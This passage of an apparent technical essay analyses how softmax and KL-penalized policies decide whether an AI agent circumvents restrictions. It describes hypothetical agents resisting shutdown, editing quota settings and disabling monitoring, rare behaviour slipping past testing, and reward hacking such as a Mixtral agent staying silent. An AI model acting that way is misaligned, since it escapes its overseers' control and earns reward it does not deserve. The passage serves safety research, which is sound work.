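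Developers may not always know which KL penalty they are using. GX-Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that GRPO may have accidentally estimated forward KL instead of the reverse KL its designers intended. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better in mathematics tests with a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more random than the task required.

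## When small gains add up

At a temperature of 0.1, a gain of 0.01 barely changes how a soft policy makes a single choice between two plans. But the same policy can circumvent a restriction often if the gain is larger, if there are many ways around the restriction, if the agent faces the decision many times, or if one act of circumvention keeps adding utility over a long task.

### Gains relative to the temperature

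Softmax and KL-regularized policies respond to g/τ, so multiplying every utility by the same number changes their behaviour unless the temperature rises in proportion. With the temperature fixed at 0.1, the running example gives these probabilities of circumventing:

| Utilities multiplied by | Gap | Exact maximization | Softmax | KL penalty, reference of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |
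| 10 | 0.1 | 100% | 73.1% | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 99.995% | 2.2% |

If a developer raises the reward for a finished job from 1 to 100 without changing the penalty weight, they have in effect divided the weight by 100. People seem to judge gaps in utility relative to the stakes, but the choices of a policy with a fixed temperature depend on the absolute size of those gaps.

The difference in utility can also be large from the start. People who write about AI safety disagree about whether softmax would weaken the standard argument that a powerful AI would resist shutdown. One view is that it would make almost no difference, because an AI with a flawed utility function would expect far more utility from staying on. Softmax would then give resistance a probability close to 1, much as arg-max would.

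A small reduction in the chance of shutdown can be worth enough to change the choices of an agent that cares about the distant future. Suppose the agent expects to finish 1,000 more jobs, each worth 1, unless somebody shuts it down now. An action that lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 1, and a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 chooses it over doing nothing 99.995 percent of the time. If the reference policy takes that action once in a million times, an agent with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 takes it with a probability of only 2.2 percent. But if an equally rare action lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.2 percentage points, the KL-regularized agent takes it with a probability of 99.8 percent.

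An agent that cares only about its current job, worth 1, gains 0.001 from lowering the chance of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points. A softmax agent would take that action 50.25 percent of the time. The claim that the gap would be vast therefore depends on what the agent values and how far ahead it looks, and it doesn't hold for every agent that could be shut down.

### Noise in long-range plans

The opposing view is that practical planners will use something closer to softmax. Errors compound as a plan reaches further into the future, so an agent's estimates of distant value are very uncertain, and taking the maximum selects plans whose value the agent has overestimated. On this view, arguments that assume arg-max apply only to toy problems.

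Taking the maximum selects for overestimates. If an agent compares 100 equally good plans and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the plan that looks best is, on average, overestimated by 0.025. A softmax policy at a temperature of 0.1 reduces this overestimate to about 0.001, because errors of that size hardly affect its choice.

Softmax gives much less protection against a single large error. Suppose there are a million plans, all truly worth 1, and the agent mistakenly values one of them at 5. At a temperature of 1, softmax chooses that plan about 0.005 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it chooses that plan practically every time, because the error multiplies the plan's odds by exp(40), which is far more than a million.

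An agent that knows its utility estimates are noisy doesn't need softmax either. It can move each estimate towards the value that such plans usually have, then choose the plan with the highest corrected estimate. If the corrections are right, this gives the highest expected utility for a single choice. Gavin and Jan recommend softmax for a different problem, in which a community divides its resources among opportunities, some of them fleeting or initially unknown.

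Uncertainty also does not make a large gap small. Suppose an agent expects 1,000 more jobs but distrusts its forecasts so much that it divides the jobs' value by 100. An action that lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points is then worth only 0.01, and softmax chooses it with probability 52.5 percent. If the action lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, it is worth 1, and the probability rises to 99.995 percent.

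Those who stress uncertainty also argue that it pushes long-range plans towards the same intermediate aim, whatever the agent's final goal. The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* calls this aim empowerment and measures it by how much information an agent's actions can transmit into the future. When actions have predictable effects, this equals the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent can bring about. If plans converge on empowerment regardless of the utility function, small mistakes in specifying that function should matter less.

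However, that convergence would give an agent more reason to resist shutdown. An agent that can bring about 1,024 different futures has 10 bits of empowerment. After shutdown it can't influence anything, so it has none. If its utility equals its empowerment in bits and its temperature is 1, a softmax agent chooses to stay on rather than shut down 99.995 percent of the time. The essay acknowledges that an agent about to die has almost no empowerment, and it describes an agent that seeks only its own empowerment as the classic dangerous AI. It proposes building AI that seeks to empower people instead. Such an agent would still have a reason to stay on whenever it expected its help to widen people's options.

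It is therefore reasonable to argue that softmax is a better planning rule when there are many similar plans with small, independent errors. This doesn't mean that a soft planner would accept shutdown, which depends on how large the utility gap is relative to the temperature.

### Many routes around one restriction

Among the routes around a restriction, only the best one affects an exact maximizer's choice. Under softmax, the number of routes also matters, because each one gets its own share of the probability. If N circumventing actions and one permitted action all have the same value, the agent circumvents the restriction with probability N/(N + 1). That is 90 percent with nine routes and 99 percent with 99, although none of them offers any gain over the permitted action.

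Many routes together can also overcome a penalty. At a temperature of 0.1, a utility gap of −0.46 reduces a single route's probability to 1 percent. With 100 such routes, the agent circumvents half the time, and with 1,000 it does so 91 percent of the time. To keep the total at 1 percent with 1,000 routes, the designers would have to make each one about 1.15 worse than the permitted plan.

Economists call a version of this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, which *Models with Multiple Choices* credits to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* describes a commuter who can go by car or by bus, with equal travel times. The logit rule gives each a probability of one half. If some buses are red and others blue, and the model treats the two colours as separate options, the probability of going by car falls to one third, even though a commuter who doesn't care about colour should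 still drive half the time.

The logit rule goes wrong here because it gives each colour of bus an independent random error. *Nested logit lecture* explains that the distortion arises when only some of the options share features the observer can't see. For example, a commuter who hates waiting at bus stops will dislike red and blue buses equally. With only two options, anything they share cancels out in the comparison, so there is no distortion. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a text on travel choice, calls the constant odds of Luce's axiom too strong an assumption in many cases.

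A nested logit model groups similar options and gives each group its own, lower temperature. If N equally good routes form one group, the odds of circumventing are N raised to the power of the group's temperature divided by the overall temperature. With 100 routes, equal temperatures give odds of 100 to 1. If the group's temperature is half the overall one, the odds are 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. As the group's temperature approaches zero, the odds approach 1 to 1 and the number of routes matters less and less.

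Whether duplicates matter for an AI agent therefore depends on why its choices vary. If a program lists plans and samples from the list with softmax, each variant of a plan makes that plan more likely to be chosen, even if the variants differ only in a file name. The permitted plan may have just as many variants, in which case the effects cancel out. If the agent's choices vary because it misjudges something common to all the routes, such as the chance that the operators are watching, having a hundred routes may make it only slightly more likely to take one than having a single route would.

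### Total reference probability

A KL penalty avoids the problem of duplicates. If all the routes have the same gap, the policy multiplies each one's reference probability by the same factor, exp(g/τ), before rescaling. Their combined odds against the permitted plan are therefore

(total reference probability of the routes / reference probability of the permitted plan) × exp(g/τ).

The formula for a KL-regularized policy doesn't include the number of routes. Suppose a commuter's reference policy is to drive half the time and take the bus half the time. If half the buses are now red, the reference probabilities become one half for driving, one quarter for red buses and one quarter for the other buses. If all three options have equal utility, the best policy matches the reference policy, so the commuter still drives half the time.

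Likewise, dividing a one-in-a-million circumvention into a thousand variants gives each variant a reference probability of one in a billion. At a temperature of 0.1 and a utility gap of 0.01, their total probability remains 1.1 in a million.

A thousand distinct routes, each with a reference probability of one in a million, have a combined reference probability of one in a thousand. At a temperature of 0.1, a utility gain of 0.01 for each route raises the combined probability only to 0.11 percent. At a temperature of 0.001, the same gain raises it to 96 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a single route. A developer who tests one way around a quota and finds it safely rare could therefore badly underestimate how often the agent will exceed the quota overall.

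When the routes differ in value, the more valuable ones count for more. At a temperature of 0.001, a one-in-a-million route with a gain of 0.02 contributes about 22 times as much as a one-in-a-thousand route with a gain of 0.01. Total reference probability is a good guide to the risk when the routes' gains differ by much less than the temperature, but a rare, higher-gain route can account for most of the risk when they differ by many times the temperature.

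### A million decisions

If an agent has a probability p of circumventing in each decision and the decisions are independent, the probability that it circumvents at least once in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to 1 − exp(−np) when p is small. For a chance of one in a million per decision, this gives:

| Number of decisions | Probability of at least one circumvention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
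| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day takes almost three years to make a million, but 10,000 copies of it together make that many in less than two and a half hours.

The small gain contributes little to this total. At a temperature of 0.1, a gain of 0.01 raises the chance of circumvention per decision from 1 to 1.1 in a million, and the chance of at least one circumvention over a million decisions from 63 to 67 percent. Most of the risk comes from the reference policy's own rate of circumvention, so even an infinite penalty weight can't bring the probability below 63 percent.

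How much a single circumvention matters depends on what it does. Operators may never need to know if an agent exceeds its processor quota once in a million jobs, but if the agent disables its monitoring even once, that may substantially change how likely it is to behave well on later decisions.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of 1,000 with the same instructions, and an agent circumvents either throughout a group or not at all. If each group has a one-in-a-million chance of circumvention, a million decisions make up only 1,000 groups, and the probability of any circumvention falls to 0.1 percent. The expected number of circumventions is still one, because each group with any circumvention has 1,000.

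Rates this low are hard to measure by ordinary testing. If the true rate is one in a million, there is still a 5 percent chance that 3 million independent test runs would all miss the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has looked for ways to estimate such rates without waiting for the behaviour to appear. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model output a particular token, in a simple setting where the model always outputs its most probable next token.

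One method, importance sampling, tests more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for over-representing them. The other, activation extrapolation, uses the pattern of the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often more extreme values will occur. ARC hopes such estimates could help prevent the worst behaviour of AI systems, including behaviour that a system conceals during training.

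The model in that setting doesn't choose its tokens at random, so repeating the same input a million times would produce the same output every time, and the rarity comes entirely from the inputs. The risk from a deployed agent of this kind therefore depends on how many different situations it meets, and it can accumulate across them under a deterministic policy just as it does under a random one.

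### Gains that last for many steps

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and circumventing the quota adds 0.01 utility at each step. If the agent chooses between complying throughout and circumventing throughout, the two plans differ by 10 in utility. At a temperature of 1, a softmax agent would have a 50.25 percent chance of circumventing if the gap were 0.01, but it has a 99.995 percent chance when the gap is 10.

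The result can be very different if the agent makes a new choice at every step. Suppose it has to borrow the extra processors again each time, and borrowing at one step doesn't affect any other. A softmax agent at a temperature of 1 then has a 50.25 percent probability of borrowing at each step, so it borrows at about half the steps.

Applying the softmax to whole sequences of choices doesn't change this, provided that the agent can choose any sequence. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of borrowing and complying. A sequence's value is the sum of the gains at its steps, so its exponential weight is the product of the weights at each step, and the agent still has a 50.25 percent chance of borrowing at every step. Borrowing every time is 22,000 times as likely as never borrowing, but the agent will almost certainly do some of each.

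The gains therefore add up in a single choice when that choice controls many later steps. For example, an agent might edit its quota setting at the start and work without the limit from then on. If it counts future gains when choosing its first action, as soft Q-learning does, the gap at the first step is 10 even though the policy is soft at every step.

A KL penalty delays this effect but doesn't prevent it. The table assumes a temperature of 0.1 and gives the probability that the agent edits the setting at the start if that is its only opportunity.

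| Steps that benefit | Total gap | Softmax | KL penalty, reference of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 73.1% | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | 1 | 99.995% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 2 | practically 100% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The agent incurs the penalty for an unusual action only once, but the gain continues for the rest of the task. With these numbers, the agent is more likely than not to edit the setting if the gain lasts more than 138 steps. If the agent had to borrow processors anew at each step, and the reference policy did so one time in a million, each gain of 0.01 would face its own penalty. The agent's chance of borrowing at least once in the 1,000 steps would be only 0.11 percent. Under a KL penalty, a restriction is therefore much safer if the agent must break it again for each gain than if the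 agent can remove it permanently.

Discounting can limit how much the gains add up to. If the agent values each step's gain 1 percent less than the one before, the total can't exceed 1, however long the task is. At a temperature of 0.1, the KL-regularized policy then edits the setting at most 2.2 percent of the time. With a discount of 10 percent per step, the total can't exceed 0.1, and the probability of an edit is at most 2.7 in a million. But an agent that discounts this steeply will also neglect legitimate work whose benefits come late.

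Considering only the next step doesn't prevent a softmax agent from eventually editing the setting. If the agent can make the edit at any step and the edit is permanent, a 52.5 percent chance at each step gives it a 99.9 percent chance of making the edit within ten steps. The KL-regularized agent would have about a 0.11 percent chance of making the edit over all 1,000 steps.

### Circumventing at a loss

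Unlike an exact maximizer, a softmax agent sometimes circumvents even when it estimates that doing so will lower its utility. With a utility gap of −0.1 and a temperature of 0.1, it does so 26.9 percent of the time. Compared with exact maximization, softmax therefore makes circumvention less likely when the agent expects to gain from it and more likely when it doesn't.

With two plans, these effects can cancel exactly. A softmax agent circumvents as often at a gap of 0.01 as it complies at a gap of −0.01. If positive and negative gaps of each size are equally common, a softmax agent at any temperature circumvents in half of its decisions overall, as an exact maximizer does.

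Good safeguards make most of the gaps negative, and in that case softmax can be worse. Suppose an agent faces a million independent decisions. In 99 percent of them the safeguards work and the gap is −0.3. In the other 1 percent the designers have missed something and the gap is 0.01. The expected numbers of circumventions are:

| Policy | At a loss (990,000 decisions) | For a gain (10,000 decisions) |
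|---|---|---|
| Exact maximization | 0 | 10,000 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 47,000 | 5,200 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.001 | practically 0 | 10,000 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1, reference of one in a million | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.001, reference of one in a million | practically 0 | 220 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax agent makes half as many profitable circumventions as the exact maximizer, but it also makes 47,000 unprofitable ones. If each circumvention destroys another team's backup, the softmax agent does about five times as much damage.

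The unprofitable circumventions at least make the behaviour easier to detect in testing. At a gap of −0.3, a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 circumvents about 4.7 percent of the time, so 100 tests would have a 99 percent chance of revealing the behaviour. An exact maximizer would pass all of those tests and then circumvent at the first decision with a positive gap. The KL-regularized agent with a temperature of 0.001 would almost certainly pass them too, and would then circumvent in about one in 46 of the decisions where it had something to gain.

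## Where a KL penalty fails to hold a policy back

A KL penalty holds back an action that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy until the action's gain approaches 13.8τ. This protects a restriction only if the measured gain stays modest and the reference policy makes the forbidden action as rare as the designers want. The first condition can fail because developers often learn the reward from people's judgements, and the learned reward may hugely overrate some actions. The second can fail because the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write, and such a model can give some probability to things those people would never do.

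### Light and heavy tails

An action's measured reward is its true value plus an error, so training on the measured reward may select for the error. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much harm this does depends on how common very large errors are.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, that probability multiplied by exp(sx) grows without limit for every positive s. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed. For example, the probability of an error above 100 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if the tail is exp(−x), which is light, but one in a million if the tail is 1/x³, which is heavy.

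Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. In the proof, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above it to c/t, where c is the desired gain. The average then rises by about c or more. As t grows, the policy departs from the reference less often, and the divergence shrinks to zero.

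For example, suppose every action has a true value of 1, but the reward function overrates a few. For t = 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, the reference policy takes an action overrated by t with probability 1/t³. A new policy takes one of these actions with probability 10/t and keeps all other actions in their old proportions. Its average measured reward rises by about 10, while its true value stays at 1. The last column shows the divergence if the reference probability were exp(−t) instead.

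| Overrated by t | New probability | KL divergence (nats), heavy tail | KL divergence (nats), light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 10.00 |

With a heavy tail, no penalty weight is large enough to hold the policy back. Even at a weight of 1,000, the policy in the last row gains 10 and incurs a penalty of only 0.29. An action with gain t and reference probability 1/t³ becomes as likely as the ordinary ones once t exceeds 3τ ln t, which happens for large enough t at any weight τ. With the light tail, the threshold is τt, which t never reaches if τ is above 1.

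Kwa and colleagues extended the result to language models, using the fact that a response's reward depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with KL divergence from the reference close to zero can't be much better than the reference, however high its measured reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, with an uncertain effect on true value. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, also rules out this form of the catastrophe. But bounding the reward has its own risks, since a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

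### Errors that are independent of true value

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can be beneficial. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy then grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero. (The tails have to be lighter than exp(−t), since with that tail there is no best policy once the weight falls to 1.)

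Suppose measured reward is true value plus error, and the two are independent with standard normal distributions under the reference policy. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the optimal policy weights each action's reference probability by exp(value/τ) × exp(error/τ), which raises the averages of both value and error by 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, measured reward rises by 4, but true value rises by only 2.

Whether the error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In one of the paper's examples, true value is standard normal, and the reward function scores responses exactly if their true value is below −1 or above 1. Between those limits, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but the highest scores still go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the score required for acceptance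 rises, the average true value of the accepted responses falls to zero.

To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed in most cases. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a sensible reference policy would not write anything like those sequences.

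Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.57 above Llama's average, but Llama had almost no chance of writing it. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35 nats, which is the opposite of the pattern in the theorem. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and it measured rewards, which give only indirect evidence of how the errors behave.

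### Overoptimization and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that further training did not keep improving a model, as it should if reward errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preference labels, then trained language models from the GPT-3 series to score well on the proxies.

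The stand-in's score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers call this overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the stand-in's score under reinforcement learning followed

d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (β here is not a penalty weight). This peaks when ln d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one.

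Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in these proxies depended on true value, so that whatever earned undeserved reward also made responses worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, penalized policies scored higher on the proxy reward model used for training than unpenalized policies at the same KL divergence, but no higher on the reward model that stood in for human judgment. This held whatever the penalty weight. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They also measured average scores, which reveal little about whether a penalty restrains particular rare actions.

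More recent results from image generators are more favourable to penalties. *GARDO* (2025) reports that training without a KL penalty led to severe reward hacking. The images earned a high measured reward but were less varied and did poorly on quality measures outside the training reward. Applying the penalty mainly to images whose reward was uncertain reduced the problem, and training was as fast as with no penalty. Early stopping can't target uncertain cases in this way. In *iADD* (2026), an ordinary KL penalty also reduced reward hacking, but a method without one did better. Neither study settles whether the early-stopping result from Gao and colleagues still holds, because both judged images by reward, quality and variety, whereas Gao and colleagues compared language models at equal divergence.

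According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems that learn from human feedback still use a KL penalty, while many alternatives have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

### When the reference policy is a prediction

Even if the penalty works as intended, the reference policy may be the wrong one. Suppose designers trust a group of engineers who would never edit the quota setting. The designers train a model to predict what the engineers do and use it as the reference policy. They want the trained agent to stay close to what the engineers would do, but the penalty only keeps it close to the model's predictions.

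*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent can be close in KL divergence to an accurate prediction of what people do and still be far from what they actually do. If the engineers never edit the quota and the prediction gives that edit a one-in-a-million chance, the engineers' policy diverges from the prediction by only a millionth of a nat. An agent that edits the quota 2.2 percent of the time diverges from the prediction by about 0.2 nats, but its divergence from the engineers' policy is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

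One might hope that more data would fix this by driving the predicted probability towards zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations it won't, at least for an ideal predictor:

1. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the trusted people would in fact never take.
2. An agent trained for reward can find those actions and make them much more likely.
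3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "do whatever maximizes this number".
4. A careful predictor is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

Their theorem makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts the engineers well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that they will maximize the agent's reward. Until that event occurs, both programs fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't change their relative weights. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

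When the event occurs, an agent can switch to maximizing reward for the rest of the task at a total divergence of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. As with a permanent edit to the quota setting, the agent incurs the penalty only once. At a penalty weight of 0.1 and a gain of 0.01 per step, the extra reward outweighs the penalty within about 139 steps. Twenty bits is unrealistically short, but even with 1,000 bits this would take only about 6,900 steps.

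More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealization that no computer can carry out. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists close to the prediction, and whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward. Step 3 is also weaker for an agent with a complicated goal, because the extra program must include a description of the goal.

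The researchers don't think the problem is specific to KL divergence. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions, would do worse. Even if the reference policy copied the engineers perfectly, a limit of 0.1 would allow the agent to edit the quota in 10 percent of jobs, although the engineers never do.

### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy of the model wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and the agent, which started as another copy, wrote the teacher's. The agent received a higher reward when a separate program scored the student's replies as more positive in tone.

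A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune. At low weights, the penalty didn't restrain the agent once it had found a profitable strategy, and at high weights the agent never learned anything. The researchers instead built a limit into the agent, so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior, but less successfully. In both cases, it used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little divergence.

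A divergence of 10 nats is roughly enough to make something 22,000 times as likely. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 comparable conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who repeatedly stayed silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent had moved further from the people who wrote the data than from the model trained to predict them. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

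In longer conversations with the same total KL allowance, the average divergence per token was lower, but the share of empty replies was about the same for the 10-nat agents and higher for the 20-nat agents. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is small.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a predictor's tolerance for simple, unlikely behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test step 3, because silence is simple whether or not it is rewarded. The experiment was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

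One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor, which keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to the engineers editing the quota, the reference probability is also zero, and an agent with a finite divergence from the reference can't edit it. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the true description of the engineers stays in the set, an agent within 10 nats of this reference is also within 10 nats of the engineers. Nobody yet knows how to build such a predictor efficiently for language models, and the agent may have to ask for help often in new situations.

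### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The failures so far exploit the logarithm in KL divergence, which grows very slowly as an action becomes more common than it was. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

½ Σ π_ref(a) [π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1]²

With two plans, let q be the reference probability of circumventing. Maximizing expected utility minus τ times this divergence gives

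P(circumvent) = q + q(1 − q)g/τ,

until the probability reaches 0 or 1. Under a KL penalty, the slope of the response is P(1 − P)/τ, which becomes steeper as a rare action becomes more common. Under the chi-squared penalty, the slope stays at q(1 − q)/τ, its value at the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues add an ordinary KL penalty, because chi-squared alone can reduce an action's probability to exactly zero, which their training method can't handle. For a gain of 0.01 and a reference probability of one in a million, the three penalties give these probabilities of circumventing:

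| Penalty weight τ | KL | Chi-squared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 1.05 in a million |
| 0.01 | 2.7 in a million | 2.0 in a million | 1.6 in a million |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 11 in a million | 8.8 in a million |
| 0.0005 | 99.8% | 21 in a million | 18 in a million |

The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters when the gain is well below the penalty weight τ, but it matters much more when the gain is many times τ. To make this action as likely as the permitted plan, the gain would have to be 13.8τ under KL and about 500,000τ under chi-squared.

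The chi-squared penalty also blocks the policy in the heavy-tailed example, which once in a thousand jobs takes an action overrated by 10,000. That policy has a KL divergence of 0.020 but a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of twice the chi-squared divergence. So if that standard deviation is finite, errors can't produce a large gain at a tiny chi-squared divergence. The limit gives no protection if the standard deviation is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions.

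A chi-squared penalty restrains rare useful actions as much as rare forbidden ones. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and a solution earns a reward of 1. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the best policy solves the problem practically every time under KL, but only 0.1 percent of the time under chi-squared. A chi-squared penalty also fails to prevent circumvention that is already common in the reference policy. If the reference policy circumvents half the time, a gain of 0.01 from circumventing, at the same weight, makes the best policy circumvent every time.

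### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues designed the combined penalty for rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons, where a model can be badly wrong about responses that hardly appear in the data. One of their examples has four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. The fourth response is common and worth 0. Neither rare response appears in the data about 14 percent of the time, so the learner may mistake the rare worthless response for the best. If it does, the KL-regularized policy with a weight of 0.05 gives that response 96 percent of the time. With the combined penalty at the same weight, the policy gives it about 0.5 percent of the time.

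They also compared the combined penalty with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built into its formula. They used each method to train Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarize text. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | Combined penalty: wins | DPO: wins |
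|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the top row, the difference is within the margin of error. The combined penalty did much better when training ran for longer or the weight was low, so its advantage was mainly that it worked better at poor settings. The comparison at low weights is somewhat uneven, because the same weight restrains a model more under the combined penalty than under KL alone. Huang and colleagues call these tests preliminary and did not compare the method with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

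Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, studied a learner that collects new comparisons while it learns. They proved a tighter limit on its losses under a combined chi-squared and KL penalty than under KL alone. Simulations with ten possible actions and no language model were consistent with this result. The paper defines the loss under each penalty relative to the best policy for that same penalty, so a learner with the combined penalty could have a smaller loss and still earn less true reward than a learner with a KL penalty alone. Neither the simulations nor the summarization tests included a restriction that a model could circumvent.

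## How training and selection sharpen a policy

Developers who train a policy with a KL penalty choose its temperature. Other common procedures have no temperature setting, and they bring a policy closer to exact maximization the longer they run or the more samples they use.

### Policy gradients without a penalty

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the simplest version, the policy has one adjustable number θ(a) for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to exp(θ(a)). This looks like a softmax policy, but θ(a) isn't a utility divided by a fixed temperature, and nothing stops it from growing. For a single decision, each step changes θ(a) by

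η × π(a) × [r(a) − average reward],

where η is the step size, r(a) is the action's reward and the average is what the current policy earns.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proves that this procedure reaches the highest possible expected reward in the limit. The proof assumes exact gradients, small enough steps and a nonzero probability of starting training in each possible situation. If one action is best, its probability approaches 1, however small its lead, but never reaches 1 because that would require infinite values of θ.

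The size of the gap determines how long this takes. With two plans, each step raises the log-odds of circumventing by 2ηp(1 − p)g, where p is the current probability of circumventing. Starting from even odds with a step size of 0.4, the probabilities are:

| Steps | P(circumvent), gap of 0.01 | P(circumvent), gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 98.6% | 99.9% |

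A gap ten times as large has the same effect in a tenth of the time. Therefore, if training stops after 100 steps, the policy still responds smoothly to the gap, and further training makes the response steeper.

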